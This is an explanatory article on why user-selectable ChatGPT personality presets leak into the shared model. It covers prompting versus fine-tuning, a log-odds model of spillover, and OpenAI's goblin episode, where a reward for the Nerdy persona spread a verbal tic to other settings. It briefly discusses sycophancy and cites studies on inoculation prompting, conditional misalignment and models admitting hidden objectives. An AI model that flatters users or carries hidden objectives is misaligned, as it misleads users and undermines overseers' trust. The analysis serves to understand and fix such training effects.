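# Why user-selectable personality settings in chatbots are hard to keep isolated from the base model

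## How a personality setting is built and what isolation would mean

A personality setting is a menu option that changes a chatbot's tone or persona, such as by making it friendlier, blunter, more playful or more formal. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had such a menu since August 2025. Its Cynical option gives dry, teasing replies and its Efficient option gives short, plain ones, but the same trained model can write both. The options differ in a passage of text that the product puts before the conversation, which makes new ones easy to add. However, when the company trains the model further to improve one option, it changes the model that all the other options use.

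In discussions of product settings, "base model" means this shared model, the finished assistant whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) serve every option in the menu. Researchers usually use the term for an earlier stage, the raw text predictor before it is trained to act as an assistant. Using "shared model" avoids confusing the two.

### The menu in ChatGPT

Axios reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) that users had grown strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and had protested when it changed. A personality menu lets OpenAI avoid choosing one voice for everybody. The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

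| Date | Change | Menu afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 with the first presets | Default, Cynic, Robot, Listener, Nerd |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 brings a longer list | Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Cynical, Nerdy |
| 19 December 2025 | OpenAI adds dials for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji | The same eight presets, plus four dials |
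| 17 March 2026 | OpenAI withdraws Nerdy | Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical, plus four dials |

Some of the personalities OpenAI added in November 2025 were existing ones under new names. OpenAI had introduced Listener as a warm persona that reflects the user's thoughts back "with calm clarity and light wit", and it now describes Friendly in the same words. It likewise describes Efficient as giving direct answers without extra words, as it once described Robot. OpenAI said it dropped Nerdy to simplify the menu and improve responses, and it moved Nerdy users to the default. No release note from then until the end of October 2026 changes the list again, and OpenAI's help page on personalities shows the same seven options.

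Users can combine any of the seven presets with four dials, each of which they can turn up, turn down or leave alone. That makes 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, even without custom instructions, and nobody is going to train and serve a separate model for each one.

### From the menu to the answer

When a user picks Quirky on the Personalization page, the product saves the choice with the account. If the user then asks whether ants farm fungi, the product builds a longer text around the question. That text opens with the system prompt, which contains instructions the user normally never sees, including the chosen setting.

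OpenAI has confirmed that one option, Nerdy, used a system prompt, which it printed in *Where the goblins came from*, its account of how ChatGPT came to mention goblins so often. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) also quotes the part that begins "The world is complex". The other presets very likely work the same way. Even the default persona, which is how the assistant behaves when no setting or system prompt asks for anything else, seems to rest partly on text that OpenAI writes. When the company made GPT-5.2's default more conversational in January 2026, it headed the release note "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update".

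Other text joins the setting. There may be custom instructions, which can run to 5,000 characters on most paid plans, and memories that ChatGPT has saved from earlier chats. Then come the conversation so far and the question about the ants. The shared model takes in all of it and produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the weights determine how probable every possible next token is, given everything that precedes it. In short form, the model supplies

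P(answer | setting text, other instructions, conversation; weights).

When a user switches options, for example from Quirky to Professional, the text (the first item inside the brackets) changes, but the numbers it passes through (the last item) stay the same. This fits the product's behavior since November 2025, with a new choice applying immediately to every chat, including those already under way.

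It also explains why a setting is at most a strong suggestion. Other parts of the input can override its text. OpenAI tells users that a saved memory of their preference for serious replies can mute the Quirky setting, and an instruction in the middle of a chat can do the same. If the user asks for a computer program or a draft email, the style should follow that request rather than the persona.

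### Why a company trains for personas as well

Nothing described so far changes the model's weights. Knowing how a raw text predictor becomes an assistant helps explain why a company would change them. OpenAI described its procedure in a 2025 post on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them too readily.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to reproduce example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI uses a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Training on each example shifts the weights slightly, making the words of the response more probable after its prompt.

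Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next, and it doesn't need example answers. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his site, OpenAI gives the model a prompt and asks it to write responses. Each response generated during training is called a rollout. A grader scores each rollout, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

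That score is the reward signal. It can come from human ratings, a program that checks a calculation, or a second model that judges whether a reply sounds friendly. OpenAI combines signals from various sources. Unlike SFT, training with a reward signal requires only a way to recognise the perfect playful answer, so nobody has to write one.

A personality menu doesn't strictly need any of this, since a written prompt already does a good deal. In his course lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Nathan Lambert ranks the ways of controlling a model's character by their effect and the effort they take. Prompting ranks lowest, and he says it "gets shockingly far, but not stable". Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, ranks above prompting. Training the character into the weights has the strongest effect.

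Lambert and three colleagues tested this ordering. They trained a classifier to recognise a persona from a model's output, then told the models to break character. The models easily dropped personas that existed only in a system prompt. Steered personas held on some models but not others, and fine-tuned personas kept showing their traits. This test is harsher than daily use, since few ordinary users tell an assistant to drop its persona, but it shows how shallow a prompted persona can be.

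OpenAI had a milder form of the same problem with study mode, a tutoring feature launched in July 2025 that ran on custom system instructions. The company warned of inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations, and said it planned to train the behaviour directly into its main models once it had learned what worked. A few months later, it claimed that its GPT-5.1 models followed users' style preferences more reliably, which describes a change in the models rather than in the wording of the presets.

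To train a preset, a company can put the preset's system prompt before thousands of sample messages and apply SFT or RL to the answers. This fixed prompt is the training context. With Quirky's prompt as the context, rewarding playfulness shifts the weights until playful answers become more probable after that prompt. The company wants the change to apply only when that prompt is present, but it has no separate Quirky weights to adjust. OpenAI says it tests many small changes to training independently and then combines them into a single updated model. Outsiders mostly don't know exactly how the large laboratories train personas, and in mid-2026 Lambert called the subject largely unexplored in the public literature.

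### Three kinds of isolation

A setting is isolated if it changes what it should and nothing else. "Nothing else" can mean three things, and people who complain about a leaking persona often mean only one of them.

Suppose OpenAI trains the Quirky setting to open its answers with a joke. If Quirky is isolated from the other settings, people who use Professional should see no more jokes than before. If they see more, the behaviour has spread from one setting to another.

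**Isolation from the default** means that someone who has never opened the personality menu should notice no change when OpenAI retrains Quirky. Spread into the default is harder for users to escape than other kinds of spread, because someone who never chose a persona has none to switch off.

Isolating tone from substance means that the Friendly setting should sound warmer than Efficient but give the same facts, refuse the same dangerous requests, and correct the user's mistakes as often. OpenAI tells users that a personality doesn't change abilities or safety rules, and the dials for traits such as warmth have a similar condition. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the instruction for less warmth is to use a more neutral tone but keep the same length and completeness.

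The last of these is the hardest to define precisely, as OpenAI's sample answers for its warmth dial show. Both answers respond to a request for job interview tips. The warm one recommends telling strong stories, practicing out loud and being curious about the team. The cool one recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, neither of which the warm one mentions.

In an example on OpenAI's personality page, a user asks whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket. Default answers "Technically… maybe" and Candid answers "not really". Both go on to credit the animal's dexterity and point out obstacles, so they may express the same opinion in different tones, but a reader in a hurry would come away with different answers. These are short demonstrations, not measurements. Still, if the examples the company chose to show a pure change of style differ in content, strict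 separation is too much to expect, especially since OpenAI describes Candid as a persona that calls out risks and gaps in a user's plans.

A narrower standard is easier to apply. It sets out which behaviors must stay the same across personalities, then checks them. Lambert gives an example that meets this standard. He and his colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, toward several personas, and he compares their replies to a user who asks where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the caring version gently suggests healthier approaches, but every version declines the request.

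In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question". It reported that comparable internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, and said that making a model warm without making it sycophantic remains an open research problem.

A setting meant to change only a chatbot's tone can also change the substance of its answers. This can happen without training, since a system prompt that asks for warmth may be enough to make an unaltered model agree with its user too readily. Spread to other settings, or to the default, results from training, when the company changes the weights for one purpose and the change also affects the model's behavior elsewhere.

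For that reason, a setting can fail one kind of isolation and pass the others. Training might give Quirky a verbal tic, a word or phrase that the model overuses. The tic could spread to Friendly, whose prompt also invites light chat, but not to the default. It could also spread to the default but not show under Efficient, where answers have to be brief. In both cases, every answer might be as accurate as before. Friendly could instead become reluctant to tell users that they are wrong, with no change in the other options.

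Removing a personality option from the menu removes its prompt but leaves the model's weights unchanged. This is enough to fix a Friendly setting that flatters people only under its own prompt, but not a habit that training has already carried into the default personality.

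## Why training one setting can change the others

A habit trained into one setting can also appear in the default because some of the weights that training adjusts are used in every setting. A two-part formula illustrates how this happens, using invented numbers and not describing any real chatbot.

### A tic in two parts

Suppose a chatbot has a verbal tic, the word "voilà", which turns up in 1 answer in 10,000 under every setting. The odds of the tic are the number of answers with it divided by the number without it, here 1 to 9,999. For something this rare, odds and rate are almost the same number. The formula uses the natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, because on that scale separate influences simply add up. Under a setting s,

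log-odds of the tic = a + b(s).

Here a stands for whatever all the settings share, and b(s) for whatever only the prompt for setting s switches on. For example, Friendly and Professional have the same a, but each has its own b(s).

Now a company trains the model under one setting, N, with a reward signal that happens to favour answers containing "voilà". Each training step changes every adjustable number in proportion to its effect on the tic under N. The numbers a and b(N) affect it equally, so they rise by the same amount. The number b(Friendly) doesn't change because it has no effect on answers under N. When the log-odds under N have risen by 2, a and b(N) have each risen by 1.

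The odds of the tic under N are now e² ≈ 7.4 times what they were. Because a also counts under Friendly, Professional and the default, the odds in those settings are now e¹ ≈ 2.7 times what they were, even though none of the training examples came from them.

The even split is also the smallest change that produces the required rise. If the size of a change is the sum of its squares, the even split has a size of 1² + 1² = 2. Putting the whole rise into b(N), which would leave the other settings alone, has a size of 2² = 4. Perfect isolation is therefore possible, but it takes a larger change, and nothing in the training requires it. Real fine-tuning also tends to make small changes. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues note in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) that ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment described above, implicitly finds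 solutions close to the starting weights.

Researchers have long built this kind of split on purpose. In *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, Daumé (2009) gave every feature of a text one general copy and one copy for each kind of source. A program could then learn that "the" is a determiner everywhere, while "monitor" is more often a verb in the Wall Street Journal and more often a noun in reviews of computer hardware. This makes two examples from the same source twice as similar as two from different sources, the same 2-to-1 ratio as in the formula.

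Spillover was the benefit of Daumé's method. When he trained a program to find names in broadcast news, its error rate was 2.37% with broadcast news alone and 1.98% with his method, which also drew on other sources. A company benefits in the same way from one shared model, since a better explanation learned under one setting is useful under the others. But *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) points out that nobody can optimise the sources separately when they share some of the weights.

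### Holding the default still

Suppose the company also trains the model under the default setting to keep the tic there at its old rate. Now a + b(N) must rise by 2 while a + b(default) stays the same. If a rises by x, then b(N) must rise by 2 − x and b(default) must fall by x. The sum of the squared changes, x² + (2 − x)² + x², is smallest at x = 2/3, so a rises by 2/3, b(N) rises by 4/3, and b(default) falls by 2/3.

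This protects the default, but only because b(default) now cancels the rise in a. Friendly has no such correction, and its odds still go up e^(2/3) ≈ 1.9 times. Holding more settings still makes the shared route less attractive. With m of them held, a rises by 2/(m + 2):

| Other settings held still | Rise in a | Rise in b(N) | Odds under a setting left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 times |
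| 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1.6 times |
| 6 | 1/4 | 7/4 | 1.3 times |

The last row would cover a menu of seven options, where N is trained and all the others are guarded. Even then, a little of the tic remains in *a*, and it would show up under a preset that the company adds the following year.

### What a reward under one setting leaves open

In reinforcement learning for N, the grader scores only rollouts written under N's prompt. Two models that behave alike under N get the same score, even if one uses "voilà" only under N and the other uses it everywhere, so the score doesn't steer training towards the first. Supervised fine-tuning has the same gap because its objective constrains behaviour only under the training prompt, as *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes.

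The KL penalty, a common safeguard, reduces this spillover but doesn't prevent it. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives the usual form, in which the reference is the model after SFT and the penalty applies to the same prompts as the reward. If all of those prompts carry N's system prompt, the penalty limits the total a + b(N) but doesn't control how that total is split between a and b(N). For example, if the penalty halves the rise under N from 2 to 1 and a still makes up half of it, the odds under the other settings go up 1.6 times. The company gets less of the tic under every setting, but also less of the playfulness that came with it, which it may have wanted under N.

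A large developer also trains on mathematics, code and ordinary conversation, mostly without a persona. All of that training affects a, but it suppresses the tic only if the tic is penalized. A program that checks a calculation gives full marks to a correct answer with or without "voilà" in front of it. To keep a + b(default) in place, the training has to penalize the word under the default, or compare the new answers with those the model gave before. Developers therefore have to train for separation too, using examples or penalties from the settings that are supposed to stay the same.

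### A concentrated tic may still have spread

The tic can spread to other settings even if most of the answers containing it still come from N. Suppose, to use more invented numbers, that it appears in 80 of every 10,000 answers under N and in 1 of every 10,000 elsewhere, and that N accounts for 2.5% of all answers. Out of 2 million answers, 50,000 come from N, and 400 of those contain the tic. Of the other 1,950,000, 195 contain it. N then accounts for 67% of the tics, so a company that looks through its traffic might wrongly conclude that the tic has stayed under N.

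Then training doubles both rates. The counts become 800 and 390, so N still accounts for 67% of the tic's appearances, but people who have never selected N now see it twice as often. These proportions are plausible, since OpenAI reported that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

In the formula, doubling both rates is a rise of about 0.69 in a alone. The even split from earlier is even more misleading. Starting from the same rates of 80 and 1 per 10,000, raising a and b(N) by 1 each increases N's share of the tics from 67% to 84%, while the rate under the other settings grows 2.7 times. Anyone watching the share would think the habit was becoming more confined to N. The ratio of the odds under N to the odds under another setting depends only on the difference between their b's, not on a. To detect spread, a company has to compare the rate under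 the other settings before and after training.

### How much crosses over

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the same question in more general terms. Their subject is a technique of asking for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less when not asked, and an appendix sketches why it might work. They write T(M, C) for the extent to which a model M, in a context C, shows a trait T. They then define a ratio:

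k = (change in T under a neutral prompt) / (change in T under the training prompt).

The value of k measures how much of the effect of training carries over to another setting, from none at 0 to all of it at 1, and is expected to fall somewhere in between. On the log-odds scale, the formula gives k = 1/2 after training under N alone. When training also keeps the default unchanged, k is 0 for the default and 1/3 for a third setting.

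Wichers and colleagues also measured k. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers written to be both playful and brief, or both empathetic and playful, with a line such as "Write a playful response" after each instruction. GPT-4.1 mini then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to prompts with and without that line, scoring them from 0 to 100 on eight traits, including confidence and skepticism. Across 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, but slightly lower where the effects were large.

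That is much more spread than an even split, but a single adjective provides far less context than the long system prompt of a personality preset. Wichers and colleagues recommend simple prompts to help effects carry over, and they warn that k depends on the scale chosen for the trait. OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. This again puts k near 1 on the log-odds scale, although a full persona might be expected to give a lower figure.

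In this sketch, training changes a trait under N only by the gap between the level the reward favours and the level N's prompt already produces, and the change elsewhere is k times that gap. Suppose N's prompt already supplied 1.5 of the 2 points of log-odds before training. Training would then add only 0.5, and with an even split the odds elsewhere would be multiplied by 1.3 instead of 2.7. Verbal tics are a bad case because presets don't include instructions like "say voilà a lot", so training has to make up the whole gap.

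The breadth of the prompt may matter too. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit factual errors, then tested whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. A system prompt that asked for the exact trained behaviour reduced the carry-over, while one that set up a broad persona of "uncompromising honesty" increased it. Personality presets look more like the broad persona. However, the experiment measured spread from one behaviour to a related one, and the paper cautions that such effects probably need tuning case by case.

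### Where real networks depart from the formula

A real network has many shared parts, not just the one in the formula. In Tomihari's analysis of reinforcement learning, a training step on one prompt changes the output on another according to a measure of similarity between the two. Part of that measure compares the model's internal feature vectors. The average cosine similarity of these vectors across distinct samples (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.61 and 0.66 in two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B respectively. Two settings in the formula have a similarity of 0.5, so its even split isn't unreasonable.

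Tomihari shows that when the vectors all point in broadly the same direction, this part of the update boosts the rewarded word more than any other word, whatever the context. However, the samples weren't personality settings, and the other part of the measure can distinguish contexts much better.

When settings share many parts, the spread should also vary from setting to setting. If the formula includes another part, c, that only the chatty settings share, the log-odds under N become a + c + b(N), and a rise of 2 divides into three equal parts of 2/3. The odds are then multiplied by 3.8 for Friendly, which has both a and c, and by 1.9 for Efficient, which has only a. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a gradient of this kind for behaviours that inoculation had suppressed. The closer a prompt was to the training prompt in the model's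 internal activity, the more strongly it brought the behaviour back, and this closeness predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did.

The even split also assumes that a and b(N) affect the log-odds equally. If the network responds three times as strongly to N's prompt, so that the log-odds are a + 3b(N), the same training raises a by only 0.2 and multiplies the odds elsewhere by 1.2. If it responds a third as strongly, a rises by 1.8 and the odds elsewhere are multiplied by about 6. Large models can learn behavior that depends sharply on the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training under a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing where that prompt is absent, so some separation may occur by default. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on malicious fish recipes mixed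 with harmless data of a similar form misbehaved in contexts to do with the sea or the word "fish".

Treating fine-tuning as a sum of small, separate effects is itself an approximation. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues show that it works well when training stays close to the original weights, and they cite earlier experiments in which it didn't hold.

The formula also seems to underestimate how much guarding the default helps. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to mention goblins under one prompt and held only its default behaviour fixed, the average rate of goblin mentions under other prompts was 4.5%, against 39.4% without the guard. The formula would produce a similar result if the default had no part of its own, so that its log-odds were just a. Holding the default fixed would then hold a fixed, so the whole rise of 2 would have to go into b(N) and no other setting would change.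 Zhao and colleagues propose something similar, a default persona that underlies all the others. If they are right, guarding the default protects most of the other settings, but if the default has its own separate part, a company would have to guard every setting individually.

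## The goblin case at OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is a rare public account of a habit spreading beyond one personality setting in a commercial chatbot. ChatGPT had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant for the Nerdy setting. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users had reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "brutal little goblin of a dynamic".

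### From a few complaints to the Nerdy setting

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include both words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

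Mentions of the creatures rose much more with GPT-5.4, a few months later. PC Gamer, reporting on OpenAI's post, gives an increase of 3,881% under the Nerdy setting compared with GPT-5.2, or roughly 40 times as many. OpenAI investigated again and found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

Nerdy accounted for 66.7% of the goblin mentions and 2.5% of the answers, so its share of the mentions was 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7 times its share of the answers. For all other answers combined, the ratio was 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34. Dividing 26.7 by 0.34 gives about 78, so the average Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average answer elsewhere.

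OpenAI argued that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That's a fair argument against a trend that affects every setting equally, but it doesn't show that training for Nerdy was responsible. Nerdy's system prompt called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the quirkiness. People who choose Nerdy may also ask more often about fantasy games, where goblins are common. Either the prompt or these questions could produce a large gap between settings without any training for Nerdy.

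### Inside the training runs

OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

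Comparing answers to the same task is a good design because it controls for topic. If a question about folklore prompts mentions of goblins, it does so in both sets of answers.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with the reward favoring creatures in 16 of them. If the reward had been equally likely to favor or disfavor creatures in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favor them in 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even for an audit that small. The percentage doesn't measure how large the advantage was, though, and a small bonus in most datasets can have a different effect from a large one in a few.

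The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness instead. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and scoring it again would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

A biased reward explains why the model mentioned goblins with the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI applied the reward, but does not by itself explain why it mentioned them elsewhere. To check whether the behavior had carried over, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI concluded that the Nerdy training had also caused the increase outside that personality.

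An equal proportional rise can still be hard to notice outside Nerdy. If training quadruples a rate of 0.25 mentions per 10,000 answers, someone on the default persona sees a goblin mentioned once in 10,000 answers instead of once in 40,000. That person almost certainly won't notice the change, but the company would see it across all its traffic.

The figures for released models don't fit an equal proportional rise across settings as neatly. According to the caption of an OpenAI chart reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026), goblins increased in GPT-5.4 "especially for the Nerdy personality". If Nerdy's fortyfold rise had carried over in full, the other settings should have had a fortyfold rise too. The near-equal rise that OpenAI saw in training may therefore not hold for the whole change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, though successive releases differ in much more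 than one stretch of training, and people may ask them different questions.

### How a habit gets into the next model's data

Spread through shared weights, as in the formula with a part for all settings and a part for each one, can happen within a single training run. OpenAI adds a second route, in which a model's own answers become training material:

1. OpenAI rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn high rewards contain the tic.
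3. Training makes those answers more likely, so the tic turns up in more rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses rollouts as example answers in supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to reproduce the examples, tic included, and produces it still more readily.

The loop can speed up because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already writes. If a model writes eight answers per task and 1 answer in 10,000 contains a goblin, only about 1 task in 1,250 will produce a goblin answer that can be rewarded. If fine-tuning has raised the rate to 1 in 100, about 1 task in 13 will.

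Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't distinguish the parts of an answer that earned the reward from the parts that didn't. If a clear, funny explanation of ovens contains a goblin, the model learns both. OpenAI mentions preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better, as another source of the goblins. If the better answer contains a goblin, training on these pairs can reinforce it.

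A model that starts from entirely new weights can also learn an older model's habit if the company fine-tunes it on the older model's answers. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

How far the goblin habit spreads depends largely on whether the reused answers kept their system prompt. If an answer written under Nerdy goes into the training data with Nerdy's prompt, the next model learns to mention goblins after that prompt, and the habit reaches other settings only through whatever they share with Nerdy. Without the prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers.

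With a 78-to-1 ratio, even a small share of Nerdy answers in the training data could noticeably raise the overall rate of goblin mentions. If 100,000 example answers had the same proportions as ChatGPT's traffic, 2,500 would come from Nerdy. If ordinary answers contained 1 mention per 10,000 and Nerdy answers 78, the ordinary answers would supply about 10 mentions and the Nerdy answers about 20. A model that learned to imitate this collection without the prompts would produce about 2.9 mentions per 10,000 answers under every setting, nearly three times the ordinary rate.

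OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts, how many of the examples in GPT-5.5's data came from Nerdy, or what share of the data those examples were. It says only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a tic. The search found the creatures in the data, but it doesn't show how much of the habit the data caused.

### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. It gave other reasons in the release note, but the April post lists the withdrawal among the steps that ended the goblin mentions. OpenAI says mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, because Nerdy had been withdrawn.

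Such a fall can happen without any change to the model. If everyone who had used Nerdy moved to settings with the ordinary rate, total mentions would drop to 33.3 / 97.5, or about 34% of their earlier level. People who had never chosen Nerdy would see as many goblins as before.

OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

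GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The biased reward and the fine-tuning data could both have contributed. OpenAI may have used the reward to train GPT-5.5, and the fine-tuning data certainly included answers that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it is comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 before or after Nerdy's withdrawal. If GPT-5.5 exceeded the earlier, higher level, its ordinary answers must have mentioned creatures more than 2.9 times as often as GPT-5.4's ordinary answers. This is the same figure as for the collection of answers without prompts, because a model that imitates the old product's average answer mentions goblins as often as that product did on average, even when users can no longer select Nerdy.

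Employees noticed the creatures as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. The model was already trained, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt. Willison (2026) reproduced the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception when the creature is clearly relevant to the user's request.

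The creatures named in the instruction are the same ones that OpenAI lists as tic words in its post. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction was in a file that OpenAI posted on GitHub as part of making Codex's command-line tool open source. It came soon after a line telling the model to match the tone of its final answer to its personality, so OpenAI was asking Codex for a personality while ruling out one of the habits that had come with it.

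An instruction like this can suppress the creatures only in products that include it. OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back. It copies Codex's instructions, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest, without changing the model's weights.

Users of other products also noticed the habit. The Indian Express reports that the first people to spot it in GPT-5.5 had connected the model to OpenClaw, a tool that lets AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. One of them found that the model "can't stop speaking of bugs as 'gremlins' and 'goblins'".

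### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's post is best read as a case report. The company admits to an embarrassing mistake, which makes its account more credible. But it chose what to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the audit because they lack access to its traffic, rewards and training runs.

The text of OpenAI's post contains no absolute rates. A rise of 175% could take a word from 4 mentions per 100,000 answers to 11, which few users would notice, or from 4 per 1,000 to 11, which many would. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from the days when the habit became news, suggests that mentions were rare in simple exchanges. It describes about an hour of putting single questions to GPT models, with and without the Codex instructions, without getting a goblin in ordinary replies. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because if 1 answer in 1,000 contained a goblin, 100 test answers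 would contain none about 90% of the time.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reproduces outside evidence that the habit exists. Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different chatbots, had plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll". Its version of GPT-5.5 ran without OpenAI's ban on mentioning creatures. The plot doesn't show what role Nerdy played, which only OpenAI could investigate. The ban is also some evidence of the habit. In a post that Engadget quotes, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, reasoned that companies keep system prompts short, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the ban.

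OpenAI does not report training the same model both with and without the Nerdy reward. Something else in the training, such as another reward that favored whimsy more weakly, could therefore have raised mentions under both conditions. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out. A second run without that reward would have been a more direct test, though an expensive one for a model of this size. Zhao and colleagues later imitated the goblin habit in a small model, where they could control the training data.

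It is also unclear why the reward favoured creatures. *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* (Kerns, 2026) says only that the company "(kind of)" explained it. NDTV Profit's *Ghost In The Code* suggests that the model associated nerds with *The Lord of the Rings* and *Dungeons & Dragons*. Before OpenAI published its account, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a model trying too hard to write well had started overusing a trick that a couple of human raters had liked.

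In his guess, Alexander assumes that people scored the answers, and Mother Jones also describes human evaluators. OpenAI doesn't say who or what scored answers for Nerdy. If a second model scored them using a description of the persona, that description alone might have been enough to make it reward goblins. A model grading for playful language and an appreciation of strangeness could easily score an answer that mentions a goblin above one that uses a plain noun.

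The habit may also predate the Nerdy reward. OpenAI says it first saw the pattern clearly after GPT-5.1, but that the pattern may have started earlier. Some users date the first goblin references to April 2025, about four months before ChatGPT had a personality menu. If they're right, the reward probably amplified a habit the model already had. Its effect would still have spread beyond the Nerdy personality, but removing the reward wouldn't remove the habit's original source.

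### Was the fix superficial?

Some critics called OpenAI's fix superficial and saw a deeper problem in reinforcement learning that the company doesn't understand well. The Codex instruction is superficial, and OpenAI presents it only as a way to mitigate the problem in a model it had already trained. The criticism applies less to removing the reward and filtering the data, which address the causes OpenAI had identified.

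Filtering by word catches goblins and raccoons but not the tendency to make whimsical comparisons that may have produced them. If another reward still favours such comparisons, the model could settle on a different image, such as haunted furniture, which a filter for creatures would miss.

The complaint about understanding has more to support it. OpenAI saw the first rise in November 2025 but hadn't found the cause by the time it began training GPT-5.5, and it then had to release that model with the habit still in its weights. The company says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour and fixing problems at their root, but its post doesn't include results from using them on anything else. OpenAI was also lucky that the habit involved a word it could count, which wouldn't have been the case if training had made every setting slightly more confident or less willing to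 disagree.

Mother Jones compared the episode to xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and questioned how seriously companies take safety if their models are so easy to manipulate. The comparison is loose, because xAI blamed an unauthorised change by an employee, whereas the goblins came from training that OpenAI had approved for a feature. That makes the OpenAI case more relevant to personality settings, since tighter control over who may change the model wouldn't have prevented the goblins.

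Later models could show whether the remedies worked. If OpenAI's explanation is right, a model trained from the start without the biased reward and the creature-filled examples should mention goblins less often than GPT-5.5, even with no instruction against them. Low counts in a product that still has the instruction wouldn't be enough to show this, since the instruction itself could be keeping them low. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked in April that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". There seem to be no published counts for either model that allow a comparison with earlier ones.

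## Experiments that train under one prompt and test under others

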